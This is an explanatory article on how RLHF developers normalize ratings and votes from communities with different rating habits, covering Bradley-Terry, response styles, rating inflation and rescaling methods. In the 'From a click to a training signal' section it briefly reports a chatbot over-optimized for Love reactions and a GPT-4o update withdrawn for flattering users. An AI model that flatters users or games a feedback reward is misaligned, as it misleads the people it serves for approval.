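# Normalizing preference feedback from communities with different rating habits and audience sizes

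## What a community's score is made of

Preference feedback is a record of what people liked, such as an upvote on a forum, a rating of four stars out of five, or a choice between two answers to the same question. Developers collect large amounts of it to train AI systems, because most people can recognize a good answer far more easily than they can write rules for one. The feedback usually comes from several communities, each a group whose feedback developers treat as one source, such as a forum, a country's survey respondents, or a pool of paid raters. Communities differ in their rating habits, meaning the way they turn an opinion into a score. Normalization is any transformation meant to make scores from different sources comparable.

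Normalization is hard because communities differ in their opinions as well as their rating habits. If one forum's scores run three points above another's, its members may be more generous raters, or they may like what they read more than the other forum's members do. An adjustment that corrects for generosity in the first case would erase a real difference of opinion in the second.

### From a click to a training signal

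A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. It learns the bad patterns in that writing along with the good ones, so developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest version of RLHF into four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings wherever more than one person judged the same output. Third, they use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any output, including those no person has seen. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

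Most reward models learn from pairwise choices. A person sees two answers to one question and picks the better one, and the developer needs a rule that connects thousands of such picks to a hidden score, r, for each answer. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

The probability that a person chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer computes a penalty, log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), for every recorded choice. The penalty is large when the reward model scores the loser well above the winner, and training reduces the sum of the penalties.

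The procedure ignores who made each choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared judgment. Where people really disagree, the fitted score is closer to an election result. With unlimited comparisons and no limits on the form of the scores, the score ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that pooled choices yield a score that depends on how the developer sampled and combined them, rather than a neutral "human preference".

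Ratings and votes can also help train a reward model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset that includes both scores from 1 to 5 for single answers and strong or weak preferences between two answers, with 25 judgments for each pair. Forum votes are easy to convert into pairs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took two replies to the same post, subtracted downvotes from upvotes, and marked the reply with the higher total as preferred. They got about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites.

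Chatbot users give feedback by clicking reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a reply would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about one message in a thousand. Training a chatbot partly on that score raised Love reactions by up to 28% in a live test, but optimizing too hard for it produced a model that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI had a similar problem after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names the user feedback as a likely contributor.

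Developers pool communities mainly because hand-labelled comparisons are scarce and expensive while public votes are plentiful. There is also some evidence that preferences carry over from one community to another. Wang and colleagues trained one model on Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone and another on Stack Exchange as a whole. The models correctly predicted 62.9% and 62.8% of ordinary chatbot users' choices, respectively. Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset (2023) holds 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, but its creators expect a model trained on the cooking forum's votes to do poorly on the car forum's. One model trained on all 18 communities predicted 72 to 73% of the choices correctly overall, with accuracy on individual forums ranging from 65 to 80%. The communities therefore seem to share many preferences, which pooling exploits, but they also differ.

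### The working equation

A simple equation separates the opinion in a score from the habit:

observed score = shift + stretch × actual approval + noise

Actual approval is how much the group likes the item. The shift raises or lowers all the group's scores by the same amount. The stretch, a positive number, spreads the scores out or squeezes them together. Noise is variation between ratings that comes from temporary causes, such as a slip or a bad mood. For example, if a group has a shift of 1, a stretch of 0.5 and no noise, an item with an approval of 6 receives a score of 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, and an item with an approval of 10 receives a score of 6, so a four-point difference in approval becomes a two-point difference in score.

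In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fits an equation of this form to individual raters. The data come from PRISM, a set of conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some raters compress the scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. Raj argues that a single line fitted to all of them describes an average rater who matches no actual person.

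The equation makes at least two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every step on the scale is equally long. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that, for star-type scales, nobody can verify that raters see the steps that way. The second is that the noise averages out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in PRISM and a set of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the equation, an error that pushes all of a group's scores the same way is part of the shift rather than the noise.

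Vote totals need one more ingredient. An average rating does not automatically rise when more people read an item, but a vote total does. It grows with exposure, the number of people who saw the item and could have rated it:

expected net votes = exposure × (share voting up − share voting down)

If 2% of 100,000 readers upvote one answer, 50% of 1,000 readers upvote another, and nobody votes down, the first answer scores 2,000 and the second 500, even though a much smaller share of readers supported the first. Exposure also varies within a single discussion. Early comments on Reddit tend to score higher because more people see them. The Stanford dataset therefore includes a preference only when the later of two comments has the higher score.

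Taking the logarithm of vote counts turns the effect of audience size from a multiplier into a shift, but doesn't remove it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper on training with forum votes, gives each Stack Exchange answer a score of log2(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one point if the person who asked accepted it. On this scale, an audience a hundred times larger with the same rate of approval adds about 6.6 points to every answer with more than a handful of votes.

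### Why scores alone cannot separate habit from opinion

The equation is s = a + b·q + e, where s is the group's score for an item, a its shift, b its stretch, q its approval of the item and e the noise. If the group comes to like every item more by an amount c, every score rises by b·c. The scores rise by the same amount if its approval stays the same and its shift grows by b·c. With a stretch of 1, for example, one more point of approval has the same effect as one more point of shift. Someone who has only the scores therefore cannot tell whether a group likes the items more or rates more generously.

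Strength of feeling and stretch trade off in the same way. Double every approval and halve the stretch, and the product b·q stays the same. A group may use the whole scale because it has strong feelings about the items, or because its members are in the habit of using the whole scale. Both cases fit into one line of algebra. For any number c and any positive number k, replace the three quantities by

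q′ = k·q + c,  b′ = b/k,  a′ = a − b·c/k

and a′ + b′·q′ comes out equal to a + b·q for every item. The noise has not changed either, so the match covers the full spread of scores as well as the averages. Recruiting more raters therefore does not help, and neither does asking them about more items. Both give a more precise estimate of a + b·q and leave its division into parts as open as before.

Psychologists and education researchers know this problem from tests and questionnaires. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review research on questions that work differently for different groups, even among people with the same level of the trait being measured. In their example, two groups answer five questions, and two explanations predict exactly the same answers. One is that the groups have the same average level of the trait, but two questions draw more positive answers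 from the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 units. The other is that the second group averages 0.8 units higher on the trait, but four questions draw fewer positive answers from it than its trait level would predict, three by 0.8 units and one by 0.2. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) derives the same ambiguity for both shift and stretch on ordered rating scales.

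Using the same form for everyone does not fix this, because approval has no natural zero or unit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two people given the same scale from 0 to 100, one of whom scores everything between 0 and 10 and the other between 90 and 100. They cite Boutilier's 2003 proof that averaging such people's scores is legitimate if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives those two outcomes the same pair of numbers. Translation may come close to meeting this condition, since raters can see a correct and an incorrect version, but open-ended conversation has no such fixed endpoints.

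Pairwise choices remove the shift but not the stretch. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a constant added to every reward cancels. Researchers who let raters differ often multiply this difference by a number β for each rater. A reward gap of 2 with β = 1 then predicts the same 88% chance of choosing the higher-reward option as a gap of 1 with β = 2. Liu and colleagues describe β as reliability or expertise, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) treats a similar scale factor as rationality, but β could equally reflect how much the rater cares. Such models can compare β across raters only because they assume everyone has the same reward function, so any difference in strength of feeling is absorbed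 into β.

Raj's equation relies on the same kind of assumption. Its approval term is the output of one reward model for all raters, so any difference between people has to appear in the slope, the offset or the noise. Raj concedes that on PRISM, slopes vary mostly because raters have different values, not because their ratings are noisy. A slope that seems to show how someone uses the scale can therefore largely reflect their opinions.

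Ignoring noise, a group's scores show how it ranks its items and which gaps between those items are larger than others. Comparing scores across groups requires an assumption or more data. The available remedies include rescaling by a group's own average and spread, correcting for exposure, partial pooling (blending a group's own estimate with the average over groups), using reference items that several groups rate and that are assumed to deserve the same rating from all of them, and comparing items only within one community.

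### Two communities and four answers

Suppose two communities rate answers from 0 to 10. Each community's base rate is its mean score across all items, and its standard deviation measures how far its scores typically lie from that mean.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean score | 8 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Answer X | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Answer Y | 7.5 | 6.5 |
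| Answer P | 8.2 | no rating |
| Answer Q | no rating | 7.0 |

Different combinations of approval and rating habits could produce these scores. A's members may approve of X at 8.5 and report that number unchanged, or approve of it at 5.5 and add three points to every score. B's scores fit a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, with approvals of 5.0 for X and 6.5 for Y. They fit a shift of −5 and a stretch of 2 equally well, with approvals of 5.0 and 5.75, which are half as far apart. The developer has even less evidence for comparing P and Q, because no community rated both.

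The plain average of the two communities' scores is 6.75 for X and 7.0 for Y, so a developer who uses it will train the reward model to prefer Y. A rates X 1 point higher than Y, while B rates Y 1.5 points higher than X. Y leads only because B's gap is wider, and the scores don't show whether B's members care more about the choice or simply spread their numbers further apart, so it is unclear whether Y should win.

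## How far rating habits differ between groups

Survey researchers call rating habits "response styles", which are tendencies to favor certain parts of a scale regardless of the question. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) lists the main ones. Acquiescent responding is a tendency to agree or answer positively, and disacquiescent responding is a tendency to disagree. Extreme responding favors the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding favors the middle.

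Acquiescence raises a group's average, much like a shift. Extreme and midpoint responding change the stretch around the middle of the scale. Suppose a group's members halve every answer's distance from the midpoint of a five-point scale, giving a 4 instead of a 5 and a 2 instead of a 1. This single habit makes the group look harsh about good items and generous about bad ones. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, add that if all the questions point in the same direction, researchers cannot tell acquiescence from extreme responding.

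### Differences between countries

In a 2006 study of 26 countries, Harzing found that Japan had the lowest acquiescence (the tendency to agree with statements) and the most midpoint responding. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favored the middle of the scale, while those in Malaysia and India favored the ends. Within Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents answered differently from Malay respondents, so country is not always the right unit for grouping people. In a later study, Harzing and others found smaller differences between countries when people answered in English than when they answered in their own language.

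Customer surveys show some very large gaps. Moss (2026), in *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different*, a report from the market research company Ipsos, compares the share of people in Japan and Puerto Rico who gave a score of 8, 9 or 10 out of 10 in 2016:

| Sector | Japan | Puerto Rico | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 61% | 83% | 22 points |
| Supermarkets | 35% | 78% | 43 points |
| Retail banks | 27% | 80% | 53 points |

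Rating habits probably explain only part of this difference. If people in both places felt the same about each sector and differed only in the shift and stretch of their ratings, they would rank the sectors in the same order. But Japanese respondents rated supermarkets well above banks, while Puerto Rican respondents rated banks slightly higher. Either the figures are noisy, or the two groups also have different opinions of their banks and supermarkets.

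Moss then checked whether the pattern held in Ipsos' customer surveys from mid-2020 to mid-2025, which cover more than 100 countries and 30 sectors. It mostly did, with the same countries scoring high or low across sectors and questions. Japan scored lowest both when customers rated how likely they were to recommend a company and when separate surveys asked employees whether they were proud of their employer. Generalizations about whole regions were less reliable. Thailand, Cambodia and Taiwan were among the high scorers on recommendation, while Brazil was near the bottom.

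This consistency rules out explanations that depend on one industry, such as bad banks. A rating habit could explain it, but so could people in a country expecting more of every business, and Moss concedes that the two are difficult to distinguish. Ipsos sells international surveys and ways of adjusting them, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The pattern did not hold for Ipsos's questions about society. Answers on whether women's main role is to be good mothers and wives, or whether the economy is rigged for the rich, seemed to follow local norms and politics, and Japan moved to the middle of the ranking. Japan was last again on whether the world is changing too fast, which Moss treats as a question about people's own experience. A correction estimated from customer satisfaction would therefore raise Japan's agreement with the statement about women without justification. People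 who rate AI answers judge both quality and whether the content is acceptable, and a correction that suits judgments of quality may not suit judgments of acceptability.

Fischer and colleagues found a much smaller effect of acquiescence. They collected published average scores from questionnaires on largely unrelated subjects, such as anxiety, self-esteem and commitment to an employer, and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. If people in some countries tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, those countries should score high on every measure. The average correlation between measures was only 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.146). If a single tendency to agree produced that correlation and affected every measure equally, it would account for about a tenth of the variation between countries. The data were preliminary, and errors in the published averages may have made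 the correlation too low. Moss's figures look larger partly because they compare two countries from opposite ends of the ranking.

Fischer and colleagues also combined the measures into one index for 41 countries. Index scores tended to be higher in less democratic countries (a correlation of −0.63 with one measure of democratization) and in less developed ones (−0.55 with the Human Development Index). The researchers speculate that giving high ratings may be a form of compliance. If so, the size of the shift could depend on who asks for the ratings.

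### A pull towards the middle

Ratings of things people like less suggest that Japanese raters avoid extremes, although Japan's results in customer surveys might suggest that they are simply strict. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), 331 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The Japanese average was 2.70, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Only 26% of Japanese ratings were 1s or 5s, compared with 48% in the other two countries. Because the averages in Argentina and Italy were near 2, most of their extreme ratings must have been 1s, so a group that avoids the ends of the scale will have a higher average.

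The same data show how hard stretch is to measure. Japanese participants had a narrower spread than participants in the other countries when measured by counting ratings at the ends of the scale, but a wider one when measured by standard deviation, which was 1.17 for a typical Japanese participant's ratings and about 1.0 in the other countries.

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Two language groups, one using a new Chinese translation, gave similar ratings to technology that behaved with empathy and differed only on technology that did not. A bad translation would probably have shifted all the ratings. The difference could reflect a reluctance to give very low scores or a cultural difference in how people judge a lack of empathy. The researchers also recruited the two groups through different channels,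 which could have contributed.

Restaurant reviewers' rating habits also differ between countries. Wan and Nakayama (2022), in *A Sentiment Analysis of Star-rating*, compared reviews of Japanese restaurants on the American and Japanese versions of Yelp and on Dianping, a Chinese review site. One-star and five-star ratings together made up 50% of the total in the US, 59% in China and 32% in Japan. Japanese reviewers gave fewer five-star ratings than Americans but also hardly any one-star ratings, so their average, calculated from the counts, was 4.0 stars, slightly above the American average of 3.9. Wan and Nakayama also measured the sentiment of the text with software and found that positive language was most strongly associated with five stars in the US and China, but with four stars in Japan. This suggests that the groups use the scale differently, although they reviewed different restaurants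 and the food may have differed too.

*Does culture affect evaluation expressions?* compares Chinese and American reviews of the same computer games, so the differences don't come from reviewing different products. Chinese reviewers gave higher ratings and made fewer negative comments. They may have liked the games more, or been more polite in both their ratings and their text. People also have habits in how they write, so review text is an imperfect check on scores.

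### Ratings that drift upwards

Rating habits also depend on the platform. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. They also looked at more than 2,000 properties listed on both Airbnb and the travel site TripAdvisor. Reviewers were noticeably more enthusiastic on Airbnb, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Boston University's *Research by Zervas, Proserpio, and Byers Featured in NYTimes*. Guests may be more generous on Airbnb because hosts can rate them there, which they can't do on TripAdvisor, but the two sites may also attract different travelers.

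Habits can also change over time within one platform. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate their work. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. To test whether better work explained the rise, they trained a model on reviews from a short early period to predict an employer's star rating from the written review. On later reviews, the model predicted a much smaller rise than actually occurred. They concluded that more than half of the increase over six years came from lower standards. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

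The platform also asked employers for private feedback, which neither the worker nor other employers could see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. Private scores were falling while public scores for the same jobs were rising. After ten months, the platform began to show future employers averages of the private scores, without showing who gave each score. The private scores began rising immediately, but what employers wrote changed little. Because workers generally could not tell who had given a bad score, Filippas and colleagues infer that employers disliked harming workers' prospects.

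A shift estimated from one year's ratings can therefore be wrong a few years later. The shift can also change as soon as raters learn that their scores matter to someone, so an adjustment based on ratings that had no consequences may not suit ratings that do.

### What a vote means

Unlike star ratings, upvotes have no labels, so an upvote may mean "I agree", "this is useful" or "this belongs here". Reddit users generally upvote what they want to see more of, but the forum r/unpopularopinion encourages members to upvote opinions for being unpopular. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) found that not everyone follows this rule. One member knew it but still tended to upvote opinions he agreed with. Reddit's mobile app and redesigned site didn't show the reminder of the rule, and people from outside the forum could also vote.

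Shift and stretch cannot describe this difference, because in the working equation more approval leads to a higher score. If approval means agreement, members who follow the forum's rule reverse that relationship, while members who ignore it do not. The total combines both groups, so no rescaling of it can recover how many people agreed.

Of the 41,540 posts that Reddit users voted on in *Consumers and Curators* (2017), they rated 73% without first viewing the content or the comments. Those votes can reflect only the title and whatever else appeared in the feed.

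A small minority also casts most of the votes. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 1,966,122 votes from 18 Reddit communities. Upvotes made up 74% of the votes, and the most active 10% of users cast 86% of them, which suggests that a forum's base rate mainly describes its most active voters. Even among people who voted, the majority's verdict on a post matched an individual's vote only 65.9% of the time. The data came only from users who chose to make their votes public, so these figures may not hold for Reddit as a whole, and they don't show how much the upvote share varied between communities.

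Forums on similar subjects can reward different things. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied comments posted from 2019 to 2023 in 13 Reddit communities about gender, politics, science and finance. For each community, they trained a model to predict a comment's net votes from its text, the post's title and the time. On average, the models identified the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to change one trait of a comment, such as formality or humor, while keeping the content the same. They used the change in predicted votes to estimate how much the community valued that trait.

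The science forum r/askscience favored serious, supportive comments. Its parody, r/shittyaskscience, had a weaker preference for supportiveness. In the politics forums, predicted votes fell steeply as comments became more casual. The gender forums strongly rewarded the traits they favored, while the politics forums gave smaller rewards. Park and colleagues suggest that rules against excessive upvoting may explain the smaller rewards, which would make them partly a rating habit. The preference for jokes or seriousness looks more like a difference in values. These results are based on predicted votes on rewritten comments, so errors in the model that predicts votes or the one that rewrites comments could distort them.

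### Paid raters

Paid raters can interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them to rate the same answer twice will not reveal the difference.

Many raters are not consistent even with themselves. When people in the PRISM dataset rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, their scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about a fifth of the pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

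The evidence that inconsistent raters tend to give lower ratings comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that.

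The 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the full pool's verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. With five raters per prompt, some close verdicts would change between draws from the same pool, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

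It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency is error. Ghafouri and colleagues scored inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who thinks some privacy questions are innocent and others dangerous will tend to get a higher score than one who condemns them all, even if both apply their standards consistently. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in scores, so they can't easily be used to tell careless raters from those who draw finer distinctions. Filtering by this score could therefore remove real opinions along with noise.

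## Rescaling by a group's average, spread or ranking

The simplest normalization methods use only the scores from one source, which may be a single rater or a whole community, and replace each score with its position among them. Four formulas are common, and each measures that position differently.

### Four formulas

Mean-centering subtracts the group's average:

centered score = score − group's mean

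In the working equation, a group's mean score is a + b·q̄ once the noise averages out, where q̄ is its average approval of the items it rated. Mean-centering subtracts this mean from a + b·q, leaving b·(q − q̄). This removes the shift, a, but not the stretch, b. It also removes differences in average approval between groups, so a group that likes most of what it rates ends up with the same average, zero, as a group that dislikes most of it. Mean-centering therefore assumes that all groups approve equally, on average, of the items they rated.

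A z-score also divides by the group's standard deviation:

z = (score − group's mean) / group's standard deviation

Without noise, the standard deviation of the scores is b times the standard deviation of the group's approval, so dividing by it cancels b. This method also assumes that opinions vary equally widely in every group. Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Trust your neighbors*, a survey of recommender systems, illustrate its appeal with two users whose ratings both average 3. One alternates between 1 and 5 and the other always gives 3, so a sudden 5 from the second user probably signals more enthusiasm than a 5 from the first. Noise inflates a group's standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the real differences of opinion among erratic raters. If a group gives every item the same score, its standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined.

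Min-max scaling uses a lowest and a highest score:

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If these are the lowest and highest scores that the group actually gave, the formula removes both shift and stretch. It would put the person who scores everything between 0 and 10 on the same scale as the one who uses 90 to 100. It assumes that the best items each group saw deserve the same approval across groups, and likewise for the worst items. A single extreme rating can change all of a group's rescaled scores.

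If the minimum and maximum are instead the ends of the printed scale, the formula doesn't remove any rating habits. Fischer and Milfont (2010) describe this version, the percent of maximum possible score, in *Standardization in psychological research*. It turns a 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 into 67, and a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 into 75. This makes different questionnaires comparable, but it doesn't show whether 67 is a high score for the person who gave it.

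Percentile ranks keep only the order of the scores. Mansoury, Burke and Mobasher (2019), in *Flatter is better*, sort each user's n ratings from lowest to highest and compute:

percentile = 100 × position / (n + 1)

In their example, Alice's nine ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and Bob's are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. Alice's 4 is in eighth place and becomes 80. Bob's 4s are in third to fifth place, and if tied ratings all get the last position in their block, they become 50. The treatment of ties matters on short scales. Bob's 5s become 90 under this rule but 60 if tied ratings get the first position in their block.

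Converting ratings to percentiles removes the effect of any rating habit that preserves a rater's order of preference. This includes habits that a single shift and stretch cannot correct, such as squeezing only the top of the scale. But comparing percentiles across groups assumes that the whole distribution of approval is the same in every group. Percentiles also discard the size of the gaps between items, so an item that is far better than the next one gets the same one-place lead as an item that is barely better.

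### The two communities again

Communities A and B had mean scores of 8 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Mean-centering and z-scores give these results for the four answers:

| | A, centered | B, centered | Average | A, z-score | B, z-score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Answer Y | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Answer P | 0.2 | no rating | 0.2 | 0.2 | no rating | 0.2 |
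| Answer Q | no rating | 2.0 | 2.0 | no rating | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Y led X by 0.25 in the raw averages, and it still leads by 0.25 after centering. This always happens when every group rates both items. Apart from noise, one group's scores for X and Y differ by

(a + b·q(X)) − (a + b·q(Y)) = b·(q(X) − q(Y))

The shift cancels when two items are compared within a group, so it also cancels in the average over groups. Subtracting a constant from all of a group's scores therefore cannot change which item wins. The stretch b does not cancel, so a group with twice the stretch has twice the effect on the average for the same difference in approval.

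Z-scores do change the winner, from Y to X. They divide A's one-point preference for X by 1 and B's 1.5-point preference for Y by 2, giving gaps of 1 and 0.75, so X now wins by 0.25 to 0.125. This corrects the result only if B's wider spread reflects a rating habit and not stronger feeling. Equalizing the spreads also tends to equalize the communities' influence on the result, so using z-scores is a decision about fairness as much as measurement.

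P and Q have no rater in common, so the shift can change their order. P leads 8.2 to 7.0 in the raw scores, but Q leads 1.0 to 0.2 after conversion to z-scores. Q's lead depends on assuming that the average answer in A is as well liked as the average answer in B. If both communities report their approval unchanged, the raw scores were right and P should win.

### When one group received better items

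Suppose two forums have identical rating habits and report their approval exactly. One attracts experts, and its three answers score 7, 8 and 9. The other's answers score 2, 3 and 4. Centering turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. The expert forum's worst answer, a 7, then ranks below the other forum's best, a 4, and a reward model trained on the centered scores would learn to prefer the worse answer. Z-scores, percentiles and min-max scaling with each forum's own extremes also rank the 7 below the 4.

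The problem also arises when people choose what to rate. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues describe a customer who gives the highest rating to everything they buy. This customer may be hard to please and buy only what they are sure to like, but centering treats them as easy to please and any lower rating from them as a complaint.

John Langford, a program chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), wrote that the organizers had tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*). Langford's explanation was that reviewers differed much more in the quality of the papers they received than in how harshly they scored. Each reviewer also read only a few papers. A low average therefore reflected the papers more than the reviewer, and subtracting it raised weak papers' scores relative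 to those of better papers read by other reviewers.

Langford gave no figures, and the verdict covers only what the post called obvious approaches. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) describes a more elaborate approach for another machine learning conference. It uses a statistical model that treats scores as a sum of several random effects and takes the model's best estimate of a paper's quality as the calibrated score. Such models can correct less when there is little evidence about a reviewer. Raj calls partial pooling "the classical fix" for estimates based on few ratings.

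### Separating a harsh rater from a poor item

Recommender systems, which predict what people will like from earlier ratings, often start from a baseline that deals with this problem directly:

predicted rating = global mean + user bias + item bias

The item bias is how far an item's ratings lie above or below the global mean after allowing for who rated it. The user bias is how far a person's ratings lie above or below those that other people gave the same items. Suppose the global mean is 3.8 and someone gives 2 and 3 to two films that other people also rate 2 and 3 on average. The person's mean is 2.5, so comparing it with the global mean makes them look 1.3 points too harsh. In the baseline, the low scores are explained by the films' item biases, and the person's bias is 0. A person who gives 3 to films that others rate 4 gets a bias of −1. The part of a rating that the three terms don't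 predict is the person's particular opinion of the item, plus noise.

Wadbude, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *User Bias Removal in Review Score Prediction*, estimate a reviewer's bias as the average difference between the reviewer's scores and the mean scores of the products they reviewed. This assumes that generous and harsh reviewers cancel out on every product. If only harsh reviewers rated a product, its average is too low, and part of their harshness counts against the product. Estimating all the biases jointly avoids this, as long as shared products link the reviewers, directly or through a chain of other reviewers.

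The two forums above have no such link, so the baseline cannot separate more generous raters from better items. Communities A and B are linked because both rated X and Y. A scored them 3.5 and 1 points higher than B did, so the baseline treats A as more generous by the average, 2.25 points. Comparing the communities' means gave 3. With the baseline's adjustment, Q beats P by 1.05 points, compared with 1.8 after mean-centering. The 1.05-point lead still assumes that A and B really approve equally of X and Y on average. The baseline also has no term for stretch.

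Wadbude and colleagues tested their estimate and ordinary z-scores on three sets of Amazon reviews. They normalized the training scores, trained one linear model to predict a normalized score from the review's text, and converted its predictions back to each reviewer's own scale. The table shows typical errors in stars (root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight), using the best text features for each method:

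| | Best text classifier, no correction | User bias removed | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.763 |
| Movies and TV | 0.853 | 0.775 | 0.783 |
| Food | 0.737 | 0.642 | 0.529 |

Both corrections helped on all three datasets. On the food reviews, though, guessing each reviewer's average without reading the review gave an error of 0.599, lower than the user-bias method's. The test measures how well a system predicts the rating a particular person will give, and knowing that person's habits helps with this even if the normalized scores do not rank products more fairly.

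### Persons, groups and cultures

The same formulas give different results depending on whose average they use. Fischer and Milfont classify the adjustments that psychologists make to questionnaire answers by the source of the average:

| Adjustment | Source of the average | What equals zero afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Within persons | One person's answers to all questions | Each person's average |
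| Within groups | All members' answers to one question | Each group's average on that question |
| Within cultures | All members' answers to all questions | Each group's overall average |
| Double | Each person's answers, then the group's | Each person's average and each question's average |

Every type of standardization can subtract the mean, divide by the spread, or do both. Researchers subtract the mean when they worry about acquiescence and divide by the spread when they worry about extreme responding.

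The z-scores for A and B are within-culture scores, because each community's mean covers all its items. A within-group adjustment would not help a developer choose between X and Y, because it would set each answer's average to zero in both communities. It could still show which members of a community liked X much more than the others did.

Adjusting within persons, which psychologists call ipsatization, turns every answer into a comparison with the person's other answers. Fischer and Milfont give the example of a survey of how often people laugh and cry. After the adjustment, someone who often does both looks the same as someone who rarely does either, because the adjustment treats laughing and crying as shares of a fixed total. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the scores whether one person is more emotional than another. Fischer and Milfont also describe researchers who standardize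 the measurements of a mouse and an elephant against each animal's own body, and who may then conclude that the mouse has the longer tail.

The fixed total also creates false relationships between questions. With k questions of equal variance, the average correlation between the adjusted answers must be −1/(k − 1). For five questions that is −0.25, even if the original answers were unrelated. Fischer and Milfont tested the effect of the adjustment on a 50-item personality questionnaire that 150 students had completed. They extracted the five personality factors before and after, and compared them on an index where 0.95 or more counts as good agreement. Three of the five factors fell short, at 0.77, 0.86 and 0.92.

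Unadjusted scores can also mislead. Suppose that within each of two groups, people who cry more laugh less, but one group gives higher answers to everything. The relationship may vanish or reverse in the pooled data because that group scores high on both questions. Centering each group separately removes this effect without forcing each person's answers to sum to zero. Fischer and Milfont still prefer to estimate the effect of a response style directly in a statistical model, because standardizing the scores removes an unknown amount of that effect.

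### Tests on film and book ratings

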